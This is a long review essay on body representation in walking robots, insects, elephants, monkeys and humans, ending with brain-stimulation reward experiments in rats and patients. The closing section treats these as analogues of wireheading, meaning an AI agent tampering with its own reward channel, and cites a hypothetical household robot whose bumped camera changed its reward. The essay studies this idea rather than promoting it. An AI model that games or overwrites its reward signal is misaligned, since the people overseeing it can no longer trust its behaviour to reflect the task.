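The first module, f, estimates the body's condition $\hat{\phi}_t$ from the last 20 time steps, or 0.4 seconds. This condition consists of the range, torque limit and resting position of each joint, and any change in the mass of the trunk. The second module, π, is a walking policy that takes the current observation $o_t$ and the estimate as input. The researchers first trained the walking policy in simulation, giving it the true values. They then froze it and trained f to recover those values from recordings of simulated robots whose condition they knew. In a latent version, f predicts the compressed code that the walking policy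 would have computed from the joints' physical quantities, rather than the quantities themselves.

In simulation, the estimates settled on the right values within 0.4 seconds of a sudden change. Both versions came close to a policy that received the true values, and both generally beat an implicit policy that mapped history directly to commands. On a real 15.7-kilogram robot, the researchers compared the explicit version with the same walking policy given a fixed description of the intact robot. A run failed if the robot fell or a joint moved too fast.

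| Change to the robot | Successes with live estimate | Successes with fixed description |
|---|---|---|
| Front right leg limited to 10% of its range | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Front right leg limited to 30% of its range | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Load of 2.5 kg | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Load of 5 kg | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The paper's abstract somewhat overstates the result by describing stable walking with "a fully locked leg". In the hardest condition, the leg kept a tenth of its range and the robot failed seven times out of ten. All four changes were also within the kinds and sizes covered in training, unlike LocoFormer's stilts. The comparison still shows that the body description influences the gait, because both columns use the same frozen walking policy and differ only in that description. When the policy received the estimate of a restricted leg, the robot used that leg as a crutch and redistributed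 the stepping among the others. Nobody has shown that LocoFormer's clusters influence its gait in this way.

The evidence on whether explicit estimates are better is less clear than either study suggests. Li and colleagues did not run the implicit policy on the real robot, and in their notation it acts on the same short history as f, whereas LocoFormer's memory can be about 45 times longer. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, the disadvantage fell on the policy with explicit information, which was given the body's layout but had a memory of only 64 time steps. On ten unfamiliar simulated robots, it covered an average of 78% of the distance to its goal, against 96% for LocoFormer. The length of the memory may explain much of the difference in both cases.

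In two other studies, policies performed better with both implicit and explicit information. In *Morphology-Conditioned World Model for Cross-Embodiment Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026), a policy learned to stay on its feet from movement history alone, but its reward levelled off below that of a version that also received the body's physical parameters. In *Locomotion with Online Awareness of Dynamics for Precision Footholds* (2026), a robot carrying 8 kg crossed a beam 8 centimetres wide in 91.7% of attempts with implicit information and in 95.3% with an explicit estimate added. Even with the true mass values, a policy without implicit information got worse at loads of 10 to 12 kg, which were beyond its training range.

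A policy can even receive a full description of its body and make little use of it. Files that describe robots contain arbitrary conventions, such as which direction of rotation at a joint counts as positive. Malladi, Sangwan and colleagues (2026), in *The Robot Is Not Its Description*, rewrote the files of 80 simulated robots under different conventions and converted the sensor readings and motor commands to match, leaving the robots physically unchanged. Three policies of a type called MetaMorph, which takes the description as an input, averaged 4,030.6 points on these robots with the original files but 51.6 with the rewritten ones, far below the 1,489.6 they averaged on 98 robots they had not encountered before.

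Reversing the joint directions was enough to cause the collapse, leaving 3.6% of the original performance. The description included the new directions, so a policy that used it to work out the effect of each command could have adjusted. MetaMorph had apparently learned to rely on one direction convention. Training with randomly reversed directions raised the retained performance to 80.6%. Whether a policy uses an explicit description as a source of knowledge about its body therefore depends on what varied in training.

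### A stable group of neurons

In *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning*, Jhunjhunwala, Goldfeder and Lipson (2026) looked for a body representation inside a policy that had no module for one. They reasoned that a robot keeps the same body when its tasks change, so whatever also stays constant in the network should relate to the body.

They trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk, then to turn on the spot, then to hop, and repeated the sequence for up to 50 cycles. One network, with two hidden layers of 150 neurons, learned all three in turn. At each switch the researchers carried over its weights and changed only the reward. They then looked for stable groups of neurons:

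1. They fed the same set of sensor readings to every saved network and recorded each neuron's responses.
2. They linked two neurons if their response patterns had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, ignoring the sign. Linked neurons formed a group. They called the largest group the "self" and pooled the rest as "task" neurons.
3. They paired each neuron with its closest counterpart in the next network, because neurons can exchange roles during training.
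4. They gave each pair a persistence score, the average of two similarities: how alike the two neurons' responses were, and how alike their links to other neurons were.

If $C$ is the average percentage change in a group at a switch, the quantity of interest is

$$\Delta = C_{\text{task}} - C_{\text{self}}$$

It averaged 16.9 percentage points over 916 switches in ten training runs. As a control, the researchers trained eight networks on walking alone for the same number of phases. The largest group in these networks was hardly more stable than the rest in the first layer and modestly more stable in the second. The largest group also stayed small, whereas with three behaviours it grew to about 80 neurons in the first layer. The team found the same pattern in a six-legged robot and a robot arm.

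The gap is consistent, but the statistics do not support everything the study concludes from it. The formal tests check whether the gap exceeds zero and whether it exceeds 15 points. Neither compares it with the gap in the control networks, which is necessary to show that switching tasks is the cause. The reported probability of about $10^{-5956}$ treats 916 switches from ten runs as if they were independent, and the study describes it as a measure of consistency rather than a count of independent trials. The method may also inflate the gap. Each neuron in a large group with similar responses has many close matches in the next network, so the group could look stable partly because it is large.

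The first version of the study, in March 2026, relied on stability alone. A revision in June added two experiments on what the neurons do. In one, the researchers froze the connections leading into some neurons while the network learned its next behaviour. Networks with frozen "self" neurons did better than those with the same number of frozen "task" neurons, by a median of 1.6% across 594 matched pairs. In the other, they scrambled up to 40 neurons per layer. Scrambling "self" neurons did more harm than scrambling "task" neurons, by a median of 0.6% across 504 pairs. When the researchers resampled the data, the differences kept the same direction in 92.7% and 91.3% of resamples, short of the usual 95% standard, though a rank-based analysis gave over 99%.

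These effects are small, and they don't show that the group of neurons represents a body. Freezing neurons that were barely changing should have little effect on performance, whatever those neurons do, and scrambling neurons that all three behaviours use should impair all three.

Besides the body, the tasks shared a flat floor, gravity and a list of 48 sensor readings in a fixed order. A group of neurons that cleaned up and combined those readings would be stable and useful without modelling the body. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) found a similar pattern in classification networks, which have no body. When these networks learn one task after another, their lower layers stay largely the same while their higher layers change. This fits the four-legged robot, whose stable group was larger in the first layer. It fits the six-legged robot less well, because there the gap in persistence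 was bigger in the second layer.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by changing the body while keeping the task fixed. If the group encodes the body, it should reorganise when a leg gets longer but not when the robot switches from walking to hopping. Jhunjhunwala and colleagues trained each network on a single undamaged body, so their results cannot show which explanation is right.

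There is better evidence that a network that learns to predict can develop body-specific signals without being explicitly trained to. *Neural Fields as World Models* (2026) describes a network trained to predict what a simulated arm and a ball would do next. Some of its channels came to respond selectively to the arm, although nobody had labelled which pixels belonged to it. The ball provided an outside object to compare with the body, which the walking study lacked. However, the designers had built in channels that motor commands could modulate. It is also still unknown whether the same happens in a policy trained only for reward rather than prediction.

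### What behaviour alone can establish

Some theorists argue that an agent's success at a task implies that it has a model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove that whenever an agent can perform a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them from its senses. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the observer supplies the interpretation and the beliefs may be trivial. *General agents contain world models* (2025) similarly points out that older theorems that fit beliefs to an agent's choices show only that the agent acts as if it held those beliefs, not what it has learned about the real environment.

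Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it performs close to optimally across a large enough set of changes to that environment. An investigator could reconstruct the model by watching how the agent's choices vary with those changes. Recovery from one broken leg covers far too few changes to meet this condition. LocoFormer, which was trained on 100,000 bodies, is the most plausible candidate, but nobody has shown that it meets the condition. Even if it did, the theorem would not show where in the network the model was or whether the policy could use it for anything except walking.

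Webb's stricter sense of representation, something that stands in for the body, requires a different test. Suppose a robot with a locked knee has to choose between a short route with a step and a long flat one. If it takes the flat route straight away, without ever having tried a step with a locked knee, it has probably used information about the knee to predict an outcome, whereas a robot that heads for the step, stumbles and adjusts has only adapted. None of the studies of trained policies described here included such a test.

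The variation in training also limits what is useful for a policy to represent. The researchers varied legs, motors, loads and floors, and information about these helped the policies earn reward, but they did not vary an off switch or a stored program. In the study with three behaviours, the reward did change, but the network received no input describing it, and its behaviour changed only because the learning algorithm altered its weights.

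## How animals and people represent their bodies and injuries

Biologists have to infer what an animal knows about its body from its behaviour and brain recordings. As with the walking robots, skilled movement alone is weak evidence of such knowledge, and nearly every result has a simpler explanation.

### Telling one's own movements from outside events

When a person looks from left to right, the image of the room slides across the retina, but the room seems to stand still. If the person presses gently on the side of one eye, the image slides in much the same way, but the room seems to jump. The brain commanded the eye muscles to move only in the first case. Physiologists think other parts of the brain receive a copy of that command, called an efference copy, and use it to discount the image's movement.

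The idea amounts to a subtraction. Let u be the copy of the command, b the nervous system's current estimate of the body's posture and dimensions, and s the signal from the senses. With F as the forward model's prediction, the remainder

$$e = s - F(u, b)$$

is the part that the animal's own movement does not explain. If a person reaches for a cup and e suddenly grows, the hand has probably hit something, or someone has knocked the arm.

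Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt tested this idea on a fly in 1950. When they turned a striped drum around the fly, it turned with the stripes. When the fly turned by its own effort inside a stationary drum, the stripes also moved across its eyes, yet it did not turn back. A reflex that was always on would have prevented the fly from turning at all. The fly could have been switching the reflex off whenever it walked, or subtracting the motion it expected from the motion it saw. To distinguish between these explanations, they rotated the fly's head by 180 degrees and fixed it there, which reversed the direction of visual motion. This should have made no difference if the reflex was off, but the fly began to turn in circles, as subtraction would predict. Each turn now produced motion opposite to what the fly expected, so subtracting the expected motion increased the signal instead of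 cancelling it, and the fly turned even further.

People predict precisely when their own movements will cause a touch. In 1999, Sarah-Jayne Blakemore, Chris Frith and Daniel Wolpert had volunteers move a robot with one hand while a second robot copied the movement and stroked their other palm with foam. The touch tickled more as the researchers raised the delay between movement and touch from zero to 200 milliseconds. This suggests that the brain dulls touch that arrives when predicted, rather than all touch during movement.

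In the equation, b represents the body schema. The same command to the shoulder moves the hand further on a long arm than on a short one, so a nervous system that predicts the hand's position must contain some information about the arm's length. Some uses of a command copy don't need b. James Poulet and Berthold Hedwig found in 2006 that when a male cricket sings, a single neuron damps its hearing in time with each chirp. This requires only the timing of the cricket's command. A command copy is therefore evidence of a body schema only when the prediction depends on the body's shape or size.

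An agent can also use a recurring error to correct b. If the hand always lands two centimetres beyond the predicted spot, the arm is probably longer than the estimate. The robot arm with a stick attached learned its new shape from such errors, and the humanoid that found its own silhouette relied on a similar match between signals.

### Tests of body size and weight

Bumblebees from one nest vary greatly in size, which makes them useful for testing whether an animal takes its own size into account. Ravi, Siesenop and colleagues (2020), in *Bumblebees perceive the spatial layout of their environment*, let bees get used to flying home through a tunnel, then blocked it with a wall that had a slot in it. They tested seven slot widths, from 20 to 60 millimetres, on bees with wingspans of 18 to 33 millimetres, and recorded 400 flights by bees from four hives.

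Before flying through a slot, each bumblebee flew from side to side in front of it, for longer when the slot was narrow. A bumblebee's body is much shorter than its wingspan, so it needs less room if it flies sideways. Bees of every size turned fully sideways at the narrowest slots, while only the larger ones tended to turn at 60 millimetres. The ratio of slot width to wingspan accounted for 82% of the variation in how far the bees turned, and large and small bees followed the same curve. All of them got through, but their wings hit the edge in about 40% of flights when the slot was as wide as their wingspan.

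People walking through openings similarly begin to turn their shoulders when the opening is about 1.3 times as wide as their shoulders, as Giurfa and Luyat (2021) note in *Gap affordance judgments in bumblebees*. They may not need a stored shoulder width in centimetres to do this. *Information Is Where You Find It* explains that when an opening stands on the ground, observers can see its width relative to their own eye height, so a walker needs to have learned only the ratio between eye height and shoulder width.

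A flying bee cannot use eye height, but Giurfa and Luyat suggest it could use the speed at which the edges of the slot move across its eyes. That speed depends on the bee's size, because small bumblebees fly faster than large ones. This can't be the full explanation. If bees judged the slot only by how long it took to cross, a small, fast bee would find it narrower than a large bee would, but the small bees behaved as if it were wider. Ravi and colleagues complete the explanation. If a bee has learned how fast it flies in wingspans per second, it can use the same visual motion to judge the slot's width in wingspans.

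The bees may also have learned from earlier collisions. They were experienced foragers, and the researchers could not track what any one bee had learned because they did not mark individuals. Ravi and colleagues doubt that collisions alone taught the bees the whole manoeuvre, since wing damage never heals. Still, bees learn quickly. *Bees exhibit behavioural flexibility to learned visual cues* describes earlier experiments in which they learned safe routes past obstacles they could barely see. Ravi and colleagues say that the result does not necessarily mean bees have an internal model of their bodies or are aware of their size.

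Fruit flies provide better evidence of a stored body size, because the experimenters controlled what the flies could learn. An adult fly's size depends on what it ate as a larva, and its hard shell prevents further growth, so it needs to learn its size only once. When it reaches a gap it might be able to cross, it lifts its forelegs over its head and searches for the other side. If the gap is far too wide, it turns away.

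Krause, Spindler and colleagues (2019), in *Drosophila acquires a long-lasting body-size memory from visual feedback*, studied how flies learn their reach by watching them try to cross gaps (summarised in Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz's *Memory research*, 2019). Newly hatched flies raised in the dark tried to cross gaps that were far too wide much more often than flies raised in normal light. As a fly walks, nearby objects shift across its eyes, and a longer step produces a larger shift. When the researchers reduced this shift during learning, the flies later made fewer attempts, as if their legs were shorter. Flies that spent three days in normal light and then 21 days in the dark made as many attempts as three-day-old flies, so the memory lasts.

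According to the review *Integrative Biomimetics of Autonomous Hexapedal Locomotion*, flies start out with a default estimate of their own body size, "very large", and can correct it without ever climbing across a gap. Mutants with a defect in a biochemical pathway needed for learning don't correct it.

A single stored number could explain all of this. The same review describes a simulation of HECTOR, a six-legged robot, in which one adjustable threshold was enough. The robot estimated an object's distance from how the object shifted in view, and predicted whether it could reach the object within 12 steps. After a wrong prediction, the software adjusted the threshold. Versions of the robot with shins shortened by 10% and 30% learned shorter limits. The simulation shows that a memory of body size can be very simple, but not how flies form one, since HECTOR learned from failed attempts and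 flies can learn just by walking. Even one number can count as a representation in Webb's strict sense, because the fly would use it to judge a gap that its legs have not yet touched.

Dale and Plotnik (2017), in *Elephants know when their bodies are obstacles to success*, tested 12 Asian elephants on a problem that their own weight created. Each elephant had to walk onto a rubber mat, pick up a stick and pass it forward to a person. In the main test, a rope tied the stick to the mat, so the elephant could not pass the stick until it stepped off. In one control, the stick was loose. In another, an experimenter tugged at the mat while the elephant passed a stick sideways, which it could do without stepping off. The tug was meant to test whether an uncomfortable pull underfoot was enough to make the elephants move.

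| Condition | Average trials in which the elephant stepped off (of 48) | Average in the first session (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Stick tied to the mat | 42.3 | 9.5 |
| Stick loose | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| Experimenter tugs the mat | 12.1 | 4.4 |

Six elephants succeeded on their first trial, so practice at this task cannot fully explain the result. But an elephant might step off without understanding that its weight is the obstacle. It may generally move when something it pulls will not come, or it may want a better position for pulling, a possibility Dale and Plotnik acknowledge. The experimenter's tug was weaker than an elephant's, so it only partly tests whether discomfort makes elephants step off.

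The study had no trial in which another heavy object held down the mat, because the researchers could not find one heavy enough. In such a trial, an elephant that understood the problem should move the object and leave its own feet where they were.

### Rakes and rubber hands

Iriki, Tanaka and Iwamura (1996), in *Coding of modified body schema during tool use by macaque postcentral neurones*, looked for changes in the body schema itself. They trained macaques to pull in food with a rake and recorded from neurons in a brain area that receives both touch and visual signals. Some of these neurons responded both to a touch on the hand and to the sight of something near it. Maravita and Iriki, in *Tools for the body (schema)*, report that the training took two weeks. After a trained monkey had used the rake for five minutes, some of the neurons also responded to objects along the whole length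 of the rake. Their responses didn't spread if the monkey only held the rake.

Other neurons responded to touch around the shoulder and to objects anywhere within the arm's reach. After the monkeys had used the rake, these neurons responded to objects anywhere within its reach. In a later experiment the monkeys could see their hands only on a video monitor, and the neurons responded to objects near the hand's image on the screen. When the researchers enlarged the image, the region the neurons responded to grew too, though the real hand had not moved or changed size.

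Iriki and his co-workers concluded that the brain had included the rake in the body schema. Martel, Cardinali and colleagues (2016), in *Tool-use*, think instead that the neurons track the space around the body in which the monkey can act, and that this space had grown. The distinction matters because an animal could learn that it can now reach a distant raisin without changing its estimate of its arm's length.

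Another explanation is that using a tool draws attention to its tip. Martel and colleagues cite evidence against this from people's sweat responses to an approaching needle. After people used a tool, these responses changed along its whole length, and attention training without tool use did not extend the space around the hand in the same way. Researchers still disagree about where the extra sensitivity is. *Tool use moves the peri-personal space from the hand to the tip* lists three proposals: the sensitivity stretches along the whole tool, appears at the tip as well as the hand, or moves from the hand to the tip.

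Studies of movement test the body schema more directly. In *Tool-use induces morphological updating of the body schema*, Cardinali, Frassinetti and colleagues found that after people had used a mechanical grabber, they moved their arms differently even without it. A change in b would predict this, because a longer arm needs different commands. In The Scientist's *Tool use alters brain's map of body*, the neuroscientist Michael Arbib argued that people might move more slowly because they were less confident after putting the tool down. Maravita replied that only the features of the movement linked to arm length had changed, which makes a general loss of confidence less likely.

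In the rubber hand illusion, which Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen reported in 1998, the body schema seems to change without any movement. They hid each volunteer's left hand behind a screen, put a rubber hand in view, and stroked both with paintbrushes at the same time. After ten minutes, many volunteers said they felt the touch where they saw the brush, and that the rubber hand seemed to be their own. When volunteers closed their eyes and pointed to their hidden hand, they tended to point too close to the rubber one. Stroking the two hands out of time weakened the effect.

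The usual explanation of the rubber hand illusion is that the brain attributes matching sight and touch to a single hand. But participants can also easily guess what they are supposed to feel. In 2020 Peter Lush and colleagues tested 353 people and found that those who responded more readily to suggestion in a separate test also reported a stronger illusion. Henrik Ehrsson and colleagues replied in 2022 that suggestibility did not specifically predict the usual measure of the illusion, which is the difference between what people report when the real and rubber hands are stroked in time and out of time. Lush's side argues that this comparison is not a clean control, because people also expect to feel more when the strokes match. Matching signals probably contribute to the illusion, but nobody yet knows how much of it is suggestion.

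### Damage signals and the body map

In the robot arm with an unplugged motor, the fault showed up only as a mismatch between the predicted and observed shapes. Many animals also have nociceptors, nerve endings that respond to harmful heat, pressure or chemicals even when the animal is still. Their signals show that tissue is in danger, but to do something about a particular wound, the animal needs some information about where the wound is.

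In work published in 2021, the neurobiologist Robyn Crook injected small octopuses with dilute acetic acid under the skin of one arm. All the treated animals groomed the spot with their beaks throughout a 20-minute session and stripped away a small patch of skin. Crook told the International Association for the Study of Pain that the octopuses were probably trying to release the irritant, as they might after an anemone sting. In earlier experiments, octopuses had groomed pinched or cut skin without stripping it, so the response seems to depend on the kind of injury as well as its location.

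This behaviour might not require a map of the whole body. The brain could tell which arm was hurt from the nerve that carried the signal, and the arm could bring the sore spot to the mouth much as it brings food. Information about the injury did leave the arm, because Crook recorded activity in the nerves leading to the brain for more than half an hour after the acid injection. A local anaesthetic quickly stopped this activity.

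In a separate test, eight octopuses were injected with acid and then spent 20 minutes in the chamber they had preferred the day before. Hours later they avoided it, while seven given salt water showed no change. Octopuses injected with acid also came to prefer a chamber where they had received the anaesthetic, but those not injected with acid did not. So the injury changed what the octopuses sought and avoided. A prediction error in a robot's body model changes what the robot seeks or avoids only if an engineer connects it to the robot's goals.

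Other animals also direct their behaviour at a wound. *Impact of Lidocaine on Pain-Related Grooming in Cuttlefish* reports that cuttlefish groom an arm injected with acid, and do so much less after a local anaesthetic. Barr and Elwood (2024) found in *Effects of Acetic Acid and Morphine in Shore Crabs, Carcinus maenas* that crabs rub a leg injected with acetic acid, hold it off the floor, or sometimes cast it off. Morphine did not reduce these responses. These behaviours do not prove that the animals feel pain as people do. *The Case for Octopus Consciousness* describes such proof as impossible in non-human animals and recommends combining several kinds of evidence.

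### Phantom limbs

Many people still feel an arm or leg after losing it, and some feel pain in it. This phantom limb is the clearest case of a body representation that no longer matches the body. But for decades, neuroscientists thought the brain's map of the body changed drastically after an amputation.

The primary somatosensory cortex, a strip of brain, contains a map of the body. Neighbouring areas respond to different body parts, and the hand area is next to the face area. *Brain (re)organisation following amputation* describes experiments in which monkeys lost all sensation from an arm and the hand area began to respond to touch on the lower face. This suggested that the face had taken over the unused space, but the new responses were much weaker than the face area's own and may have come from connections that already existed but had been masked by the hand's signals.

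Studies that compare amputees with other people cannot show whether amputation changes the brain's map of the body, because nobody knows what the amputees' maps looked like before. Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2025), in *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, avoided this problem by scanning three people before a planned amputation. They scanned all three again three and six months after the operation, one of them also after 18 months and another after five years. Sixteen people with both arms served as controls. In the scanner, everyone moved individual fingers, the lips and the toes. After the operation, the three amputees tried to move their phantom fingers.

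Activity in the hand area stayed in much the same place. The researchers also trained a program on scans made before the operation to recognise which finger a person was moving, then tested it on phantom finger movements. In each participant's last session, it was right about 90% of the time for two of them and 67% for the third, all above chance. The third participant, the one scanned after five years, had already had trouble moving the hand before the operation. The lip area did not spread into the hand area in any participant.

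In two of the three participants, the patterns for different fingers were less distinct at the last scan, which the researchers think may reflect the long gap between scans. Even so, the results rule out a large-scale takeover of the hand area in these three people. They also show how earlier studies could have gone wrong by testing only the remaining body parts. One of those parts will produce the strongest response measured in the hand area, even if an attempt to move the phantom hand would produce a much stronger one.

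Schone and colleagues suggest that signals from elsewhere in the brain, including motor commands, help maintain the map. This would fit b's role in predicting the results of movement, but the experiment did not isolate that cause. Trying to move the phantom hand also tightened muscles in what remained of the arm, so the brain was still receiving some related sensation.

All three participants could move their fingers before the operation and had vivid phantoms afterwards. Because they all still felt the limb, the study cannot show whether the map also lasts in people who no longer do. The commentary *Pandora's Box* rightly raises this question, though it mistakenly says that the researchers did not discuss phantoms.

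Some evidence seems to point the other way. *Hand-to-Face Remapping But No Differences in Temporal Discrimination* reports that 42.1% of arm amputees felt sensations in the missing hand when an experimenter brushed their face, and treats this as a sign that the cortex had changed. But the location of a feeling does not show which part of the brain produced it, and weak connections that already existed could have the same effect.

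### When a person wants to lose a healthy limb

People with body integrity dysphoria persistently wish to become disabled, often by losing a healthy arm or leg. The wish usually begins in childhood or early adolescence. They know the limb is healthy, and can usually feel and move it normally. The World Health Organization lists the condition in its current classification of diseases.

One hypothesis is that the limb is missing, or only weakly present, in the person's body model, and that the person wants the body to match. The model would then describe the body and also specify what it should be like. In the four-legged robot of 2006, by contrast, the software changed the model when the model and the body disagreed.

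Much of the evidence for the hypothesis comes from interviews. In 2005, the psychiatrist Michael First published a study of 52 people with a desire for amputation. Their most common reason was that it would make their body match their true self, though some gave sexual reasons. Six had already lost the limb they wanted removed, and said they felt better than ever and no longer wanted an amputation. This is weak evidence that amputation helps, and even weaker evidence that it corrects a mismatch in the brain. The interviewees were volunteers describing their own histories, and the study had no comparison group. People who regretted an amputation may also have been less likely to take part.

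The brain studies are also small. In 2011 Paul McGeoch and colleagues tested four men who wanted a leg amputated and found that touching the unwanted leg produced a weaker response than normal in part of the right parietal lobe, a region that helps combine information about the body. In 2020 Gianluca Saetta and colleagues compared 16 men who wanted to lose their left leg with 16 controls and found differences in the structure and connections of several areas involved in representing the body. In one of these areas, the differences were larger in men who more often pretended to be amputees. The brain differences may have led to the wish, but years of pretending might also have changed the brain.

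A mismatch between the body and the brain's map of it doesn't always create a wish to change the body. The flies raised in the dark acted as if they were too large, but they only misjudged gaps. Amputees whose brains keep a stable map of the missing hand may well want it back, but they would have practical reasons to want it whatever the map looked like. In body integrity dysphoria, the map might cause the wish, or the wish might come from a sense of identity that has little to do with the map used to guide movement. To find out which comes first, researchers would need to scan people before the wish appears, which nobody has done because the condition is so rare.

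## Direct stimulation of the reward system in rats and patients

An animal's body schema helps it predict where its limbs will go, but other brain circuits influence which actions it repeats. Food and sex normally activate these circuits. Since the 1950s, experimenters have also stimulated them directly with electrodes in the brains of rats and, more rarely, people. These experiments are the closest biological analogue to an agent that can access its own reward channel.

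### Pressing a lever for current

The psychologist James Olds found the effect partly by accident. According to Norgren (2015), in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, Olds was new to brain surgery, and an electrode meant for a rat's midbrain ended up in its forebrain. He let the rat roam a table top and switched on the current whenever it was in one corner. The rat kept going back there. When he gave the current somewhere else, the rat came to prefer the new place.

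Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, replaced the corner with a lever. Each of 15 rats had an electrode at one site, and pressing the lever sent current through it. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* describes the daily schedule as three hours with the current on, followed by 30 minutes with the lever disconnected. The researchers counted the share of 30-second intervals in which the rat responded at least once. SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation* lists the results by site, including these:

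| Electrode site | Rats | Intervals with a response, current on | Intervals with a response, current off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Septal area | 4 | 75–92% | 6–21% |
| Mammillothalamic tract | 1 | 71% | 9% |
| Cingulate cortex | 2 | 36–37% | 9–10% |
| Hippocampus | 1 | 11% | 14% |
| Caudate nucleus | 1 | 4% | 4% |
| Medial geniculate | 2 | 0% | 21–31% |

The main control was a disconnected lever, which delivered no current. Rats with electrodes in the septal area, deep in the forebrain, largely stopped pressing once the current was off, so the lever itself was not what attracted them. The two rats with electrodes in the medial geniculate pressed only when the current was off, which suggests that they disliked the stimulation. Most sites were tested in just one or two rats, so the table is a poor guide to how the effect varies across the brain, but the results from the four septal rats were consistent.

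This measure gives the same score to a rat that presses once in half a minute and one that presses 50 times in that period. Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, reported hourly rates. Without current, rats stepped on the pedal about 25 times in the first hour, because it lay in front of the box's only opening, and five times an hour or less after that. With current at a rewarding site, they pressed at least 200 times an hour. Rates of about 5,000 an hour were common in the posterior hypothalamus, and one midbrain site produced 7,000. At the best sites, rats learned to use the pedal within a minute or two.

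The early electrodes excited every kind of cell around the tip. *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra* (2013) instead used a laser to activate only dopamine neurons that carried a light-sensitive protein. Mice with the protein quickly learned to press the lever that switched on the laser, and mice without it did not. When the researchers swapped the working lever with a dummy, the three mice they tested switched to the lever that now worked.

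### What the rats had to know

Each press of the lever was followed by a strong reward signal, so the rats pressed again. They did not need to know that they had an electrode. The household robot that bumped its camera came to visit the shelf every morning in the same way, without needing to represent its reward channel.

The rats did learn something about how to get the current. Olds worried that pressing might be a mere compulsion in a small box, so he put the pedal at the end of a maze. The rats' first run of the day took over 100 seconds on average on the first day, then about 50, 30 and 12 seconds on the next three. They had received no current since the day before, so they must have remembered where to go, but a rat can remember a route to a pedal in the same way it remembers a route to food.

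The brain may process rewarding stimulation and food in much the same way. In *Neurophysiological analysis of brain stimulation reward*, Rolls, Burton and Mora (1980) found that some neurons in the monkey hypothalamus responded to rewarding stimulation and also to food when the monkey was hungry. The current therefore seems to enter a pathway that food also activates, past the point where the brain could detect whether there was any food.

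Experimenters, rather than the rats, created this link by choosing the brain site, inserting the wire and connecting it to the lever. The results show how an animal behaves once an ordinary action sets its reward signal, but not whether any animal would seek out such an action.

### Choosing current over food

Routtenberg and Lindy (1965), in *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, gave rats one hour a day with two levers, one for food and one for brain stimulation. The rats got no food at other times. Some rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent so much of the hour on stimulation that they ate too little to stay alive.

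The one-hour limit matters a great deal. In 1964 Elliot Valenstein and Bernard Beer gave rats food, water and a stimulation lever around the clock, and the rats kept eating and maintained their weight. Rats with such a lever starve only under some conditions, contrary to the popular story.

Still, the attraction can be very strong. In another of Olds's tests, rats had to cross an electrified grid to reach the next pedal. Well-fed rats endured far more painful shocks for brain stimulation than rats that had gone 24 hours without food endured for a meal.

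The location of the electrode also affects whether a rat becomes sated. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed the lever more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, then resumed at the same rate. A rat with a septal electrode pressed 1,000 times in a day, whether it had the lever for one hour or all 24.

### Two patients who understood the device

People with brain electrodes usually know what the device is for and can work out what its controls do. In 1986 Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a 48-year-old woman with an electrode implanted in her thalamus to treat chronic pain. She could adjust the current with a dial. She noticed that the stimulation also produced erotic sensations, and that high settings made them stronger.

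Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the case report. At the worst stage, the patient used the stimulator all day, neglecting her hygiene and her family, and got a chronic sore on the finger that turned the dial. High settings caused episodes of rapid heartbeat. She often tampered with the device to try to increase the current. At times she begged others to limit her access to it, then demanded it back.

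She therefore came much closer than the rats to tampering by foresight. She knew that the device caused the sensations, she could reach it, and she wanted more current than it would give. Her requests for limits show that she could also predict what she would do if she kept the stimulator, although this knowledge wasn't enough to stop her.

Her case is still an imperfect example of wireheading. The electrode was in a part of the thalamus that relays sensations from the body, so the current may have created a false sensation that the reward system responded to as if it were real. For the household robot, this would be closer to playing a film in front of the camera than to overwriting the score. She also had severe pain and, according to Chemical Mind's *The Erotic Button*, a history of alcohol abuse. Either could have made compulsive use more likely.

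The second patient had less control over his device. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* recounts the case, which Matthis Synofzik and two colleagues published in 2012. A 33-year-old German man with obsessive-compulsive disorder and severe anxiety had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, a central part of the reward system. After he came in for a new battery, Synofzik tried settings from 1 to 5 volts and asked him to rate his happiness and anxiety out of 10.

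At 1 volt, his happiness was about 2 and his anxiety 8. At 2 volts, his happiness was 3 and his anxiety 6. At 4 volts, his happiness reached 10 and his anxiety disappeared. At 5 volts, he called the feeling "fantastic but a bit too much", and his anxiety rose to 7. They agreed on 3 volts, which left both ratings roughly normal.

The next day the man asked for a higher setting because he wanted to be a little happier in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, and the man gave in. He later stopped coming to his check-ups, and the clinic lost touch with him. Lone Frank, who wrote the Nautilus account, speculates that the man found a more willing doctor.

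This man predicted his future mood and had a reason to want a different setting, so he asked for one and accepted the answer at the time. Because he could not change the voltage himself, his restraint shows little about what he would have done if he could.

Neither case can show how often patients come to want more current, because doctors write up single patients when they are unusual, and these two differed in their illness, their electrode site and their access to the controls. Bewernick (2010) reported on ten people with severe depression who received stimulation of the nucleus accumbens. After a year, five had at least halved their depression scores, and the group as a whole was doing more enjoyable activities. Thomas Schläpfer, a psychiatrist who worked on this kind of stimulation, told Frank that in patients with electrodes in another reward pathway, the worst reaction to too much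 current was a tingling like that from too much coffee. Helen Mayberg, a neurologist who stimulates a different area for depression, expects that patients with electrodes in the reward system will "demand more and more current". The published cases show that this can happen, but they fall well short of supporting her general prediction.

### Wanting and liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes wanting, which makes an animal approach something and work for it, from liking, which is the pleasure of getting it. They usually occur together, but different brain processes produce them, so the rats may have pressed for the current without enjoying it.

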